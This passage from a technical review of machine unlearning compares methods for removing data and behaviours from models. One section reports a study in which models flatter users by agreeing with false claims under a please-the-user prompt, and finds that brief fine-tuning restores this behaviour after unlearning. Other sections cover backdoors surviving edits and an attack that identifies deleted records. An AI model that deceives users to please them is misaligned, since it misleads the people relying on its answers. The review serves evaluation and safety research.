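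On TOFU, the improvement is small. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and measured how much forgotten content appeared within 64 of them. The leakage score was 84.3 for the original model, 75.9 after NPO and 73.7 after PARS. On MUSE-News, they fine-tuned the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten data. PARS then scored 26.8 for verbatim recall, 35% lower than the 41.3 for SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist such relearning. The paper's text gives the reduction as 61%. After relearning on TOFU, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 for correct answers, though PARS had started lower.

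PARS also had an extreme score of −104.6 on a test for traces of training data, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better forgetting. But if a retrained model scores near the other methods, such an unusual score could help an observer identify the forgotten texts.

### Dividing information into removed and remaining parts

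Goel and colleagues compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. The secret Y is whether a text belongs to the data to be forgotten. B stands for the original model's activations and U for the unlearned model's. Their method, partial information decomposition, divides what the two reveal about Y into information found only in B, information found only in U, information found in both, and information that appears only when an observer combines them. For the original model,

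I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (information in both).

Goel and colleagues call the first part unlearned knowledge and the second residual knowledge. To estimate the residual, they train a logistic regression classifier on each model's final-layer activations and require the two classifiers to make the same predictions. The more accurate these predictions are, the larger the estimate. The table gives their results in bits for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on TOFU, plus the sum of the two parts.

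| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raises the loss on forgotten data) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference (also lowers it on retained data) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained model | not given | 0.002 | |

The sums should all be equal, because I(Y; B) depends only on the original model, which is the same in every row, but they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bit. This spread of 0.26 bit is as large as the residual for NPO and larger than those for SimNPO and RMU, so the figures can't be an accurate split of I(Y; B). The ranking of the methods may still be right. Across models, the residual correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that fine-tune the unlearned model, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership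 test.

Goel and colleagues measured a retrained baseline and take its near-zero residual as evidence that the method works, but this result is hard to explain. The original model trained on both the forgotten and the retained authors, so a classifier that separates them using its activations must rely largely on what the texts are about. A retrained model reads the same texts, and the forgotten authors are also unfamiliar to it, which should make the two groups easier to separate. The table describes only what logistic regression can extract. With unlimited decoders, the residual would be the full entropy of Y for every model, including the retrained one, because the activations determine the text and the text determines Y.

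The researchers also use the two classifiers to protect users. If both assign a prompt to the forgotten data with high confidence, the system declines to answer. With RMU, this raised a score for how similar the outputs were to a retrained model's from 0.72 to 0.83. However, the first classifier requires the original model's activations for each new prompt, so the developer would have to keep a model that still contains the data.

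### When a probe only detects the prompt

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove a behaviour instead of a set of facts. Two 32-billion-weight models often agreed with a user's false claim when the system prompt told them to please the user, even though they otherwise gave the right answer. The researchers trained the models to answer with this prompt as they did without it. For one of the models, QwQ-32B, the rate of agreement with false claims fell from 66.6% to 0.7%.

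After unlearning, linear probes could still distinguish prompts with the pressure from neutral ones, at an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. But only the prompts with the pressure include the instruction to please the user, and a model that had never been deceptive would also represent that difference. Tang and Khanna had no model trained without the behaviour for comparison, so the probes can't show whether any of it remained. High accuracy may even be desirable, because a model that ignores its system prompt also stops following harmless instructions.

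A more relevant probe would predict the questions on which the original model gives in to the user. Tang and Khanna tried this on the original models, but the probes barely beat chance. They concluded that these activations couldn't reveal whether a sign of the behaviour survives unlearning. They also found that the early layers still represented the pressure much as before, while a late layer shifted the activations in the opposite direction. This suggests that the training added a correction near the end of the network, which a little further training might cancel.

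### How quickly does the model relearn?

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how much of the forgotten material returns. This can expose information that a probe misses, because fine-tuning can reconnect features the output no longer uses. The test needs a baseline, since any model can learn from the fine-tuning examples.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues included such a baseline in a test of a backdoor, a small pattern that makes an image classifier give the attacker's chosen answer. The developer knew only 10% of the poisoned training images. Editing the last layer reduced the attack's success rate to 1.5–7.8%, but the backdoor returned after one to ten training steps. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images was enough. The attack's success rate on a clean model stayed near zero after the same training, so the backdoor must have survived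 the edit.

The right baseline depends on what the developer wants to remove. Retraining without the known poisoned images left the attack's success rate at 76% to 100%, because the other 90% of the poisoned images were still in the training data. The edit did much better than retraining at stopping the attack, but it did not remove the backdoor from the earlier layers.

In Tang and Khanna's study, ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples raised QwQ-32B's agreement with false claims from 1.1% to 65.2%, close to the original model's 71.1%. Ten examples based on new questions had an even larger effect. As a partial control, the researchers trained the original model on the same ten examples, and it then gave in on only 44% of the questions it had previously resisted. This suggests the unlearned model was recovering an old behaviour, but a model that had never learned to please the user in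 this way would be a better comparison.

Slow relearning is weak evidence of removal, because a developer can train the model to resist the relearning attack they expect. When Tang and Khanna did this, ten relearning steps raised the rate only to 4.0%. But 25 steps raised it to 85.7%, and ten steps at three times the expected learning rate raised it to 72.9%.

### Keeping the data out of the weights

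The simplest way to make deletion exact is to filter the training data before training. The resulting model is the retrained baseline, so its activations need no further test. But the filter has to catch every copy, quotation and translation of the memoir, as well as any text that an older model generated after training on it. The new model may still learn facts in the memoir from other documents.

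The developer can also confine the data to a removable module by training a base model without the memoir, freezing it, and training a small add-on with the memoir. Deleting the add-on leaves weights that never depended on the memoir. This fails if the developer later trains the base together with the add-on or on text that the add-on helped generate. It also works best if each document affects only one module. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system, for example, each of the 128 add-ons was trained on half of the private collection, so removing one document would mean deleting or retraining about 64 of them.

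A scheme called SISA divides the training data among separate models and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. In a test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, this was 4 to 14 times faster than retraining everything. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that splitting the data this way makes the model less useful.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own design uses features that people fix in advance and trains only a final linear layer. That layer depends on the data only through sums. With a single feature x, a target y and a penalty of 1 on large weights, the best weight is

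w = Σxy / (Σx² + 1).

Suppose the records (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7). The sums are 29 and 14, so w = 29/(14 + 1), or about 1.93. To delete the third record, the developer subtracts 21 from the first sum and 9 from the second, which gives w = 8/(5 + 1), or about 1.33. Training on the first two records alone gives the same weight.

An extended version of this system also chooses a setting and labels extra images automatically. A deletion can change these choices, so the program calculates how far the scores can move and rechecks any choices close enough to flip. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining, apart from rounding. The method reduces accuracy, which was only 49% on small photographs in ten classes. With features from a large pretrained network, accuracy was 98%, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data that trained that network.

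Exact deletion still doesn't hide which records the developer deleted. An attacker with only the new model could do no better than chance, but one who also had the old model could compare the two models' weights. This attack scored between 0.89 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Certified removal doesn't guarantee protection against this attack either, because its definition compares the new model with a retrained one and doesn't cover an observer who kept a copy of the original.

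### What a usable bound would have to say

A usable bound has to specify which data it covers, what the observer has and how well the model still works. For the novelist, it might guarantee that an observer with the new weights can distinguish the model from a retrained one with at most 55% accuracy, whatever prompts and fine-tuning they use. Under certified removal, this requires an ε of about 0.2. The developer would also have to delete old copies and show that the model remains useful. The guarantee wouldn't cover facts from the memoir that a retrained model would know from other sources.

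Certified removal provides a definition of unlearning, and the data processing inequality extends it from weights to activations. Proofs exist for convex models and a few neural network methods, and exact deletion works for systems designed for it. But there is no proof for a large language model whose developer changes the existing weights, keeps the model useful and spends much less than retraining would cost. Yang and Yeung state that the existing guarantees don't apply to language models in which training changes all the weights.

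A weaker bound could cover only an observer who receives activations but not the weights. If the unlearned and retrained models' activations for a prompt were always close, added noise could hide the difference. But nobody knows that distance without retraining. Activations may be far apart even between two retrained models, because networks with different starting weights can store the same features in different coordinates.

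Measurements can't easily replace the missing proof. Suppose an auditor runs a fixed test on ten unlearned and ten retrained models, and it flags none of them. At 95% confidence, the true rate at which it flags either kind could still be as high as 26%, so even this one test might distinguish the two kinds with an advantage of about 0.26. A tighter limit would require many more retrained models, but a developer who could retrain just one could release that model instead of unlearning anything.
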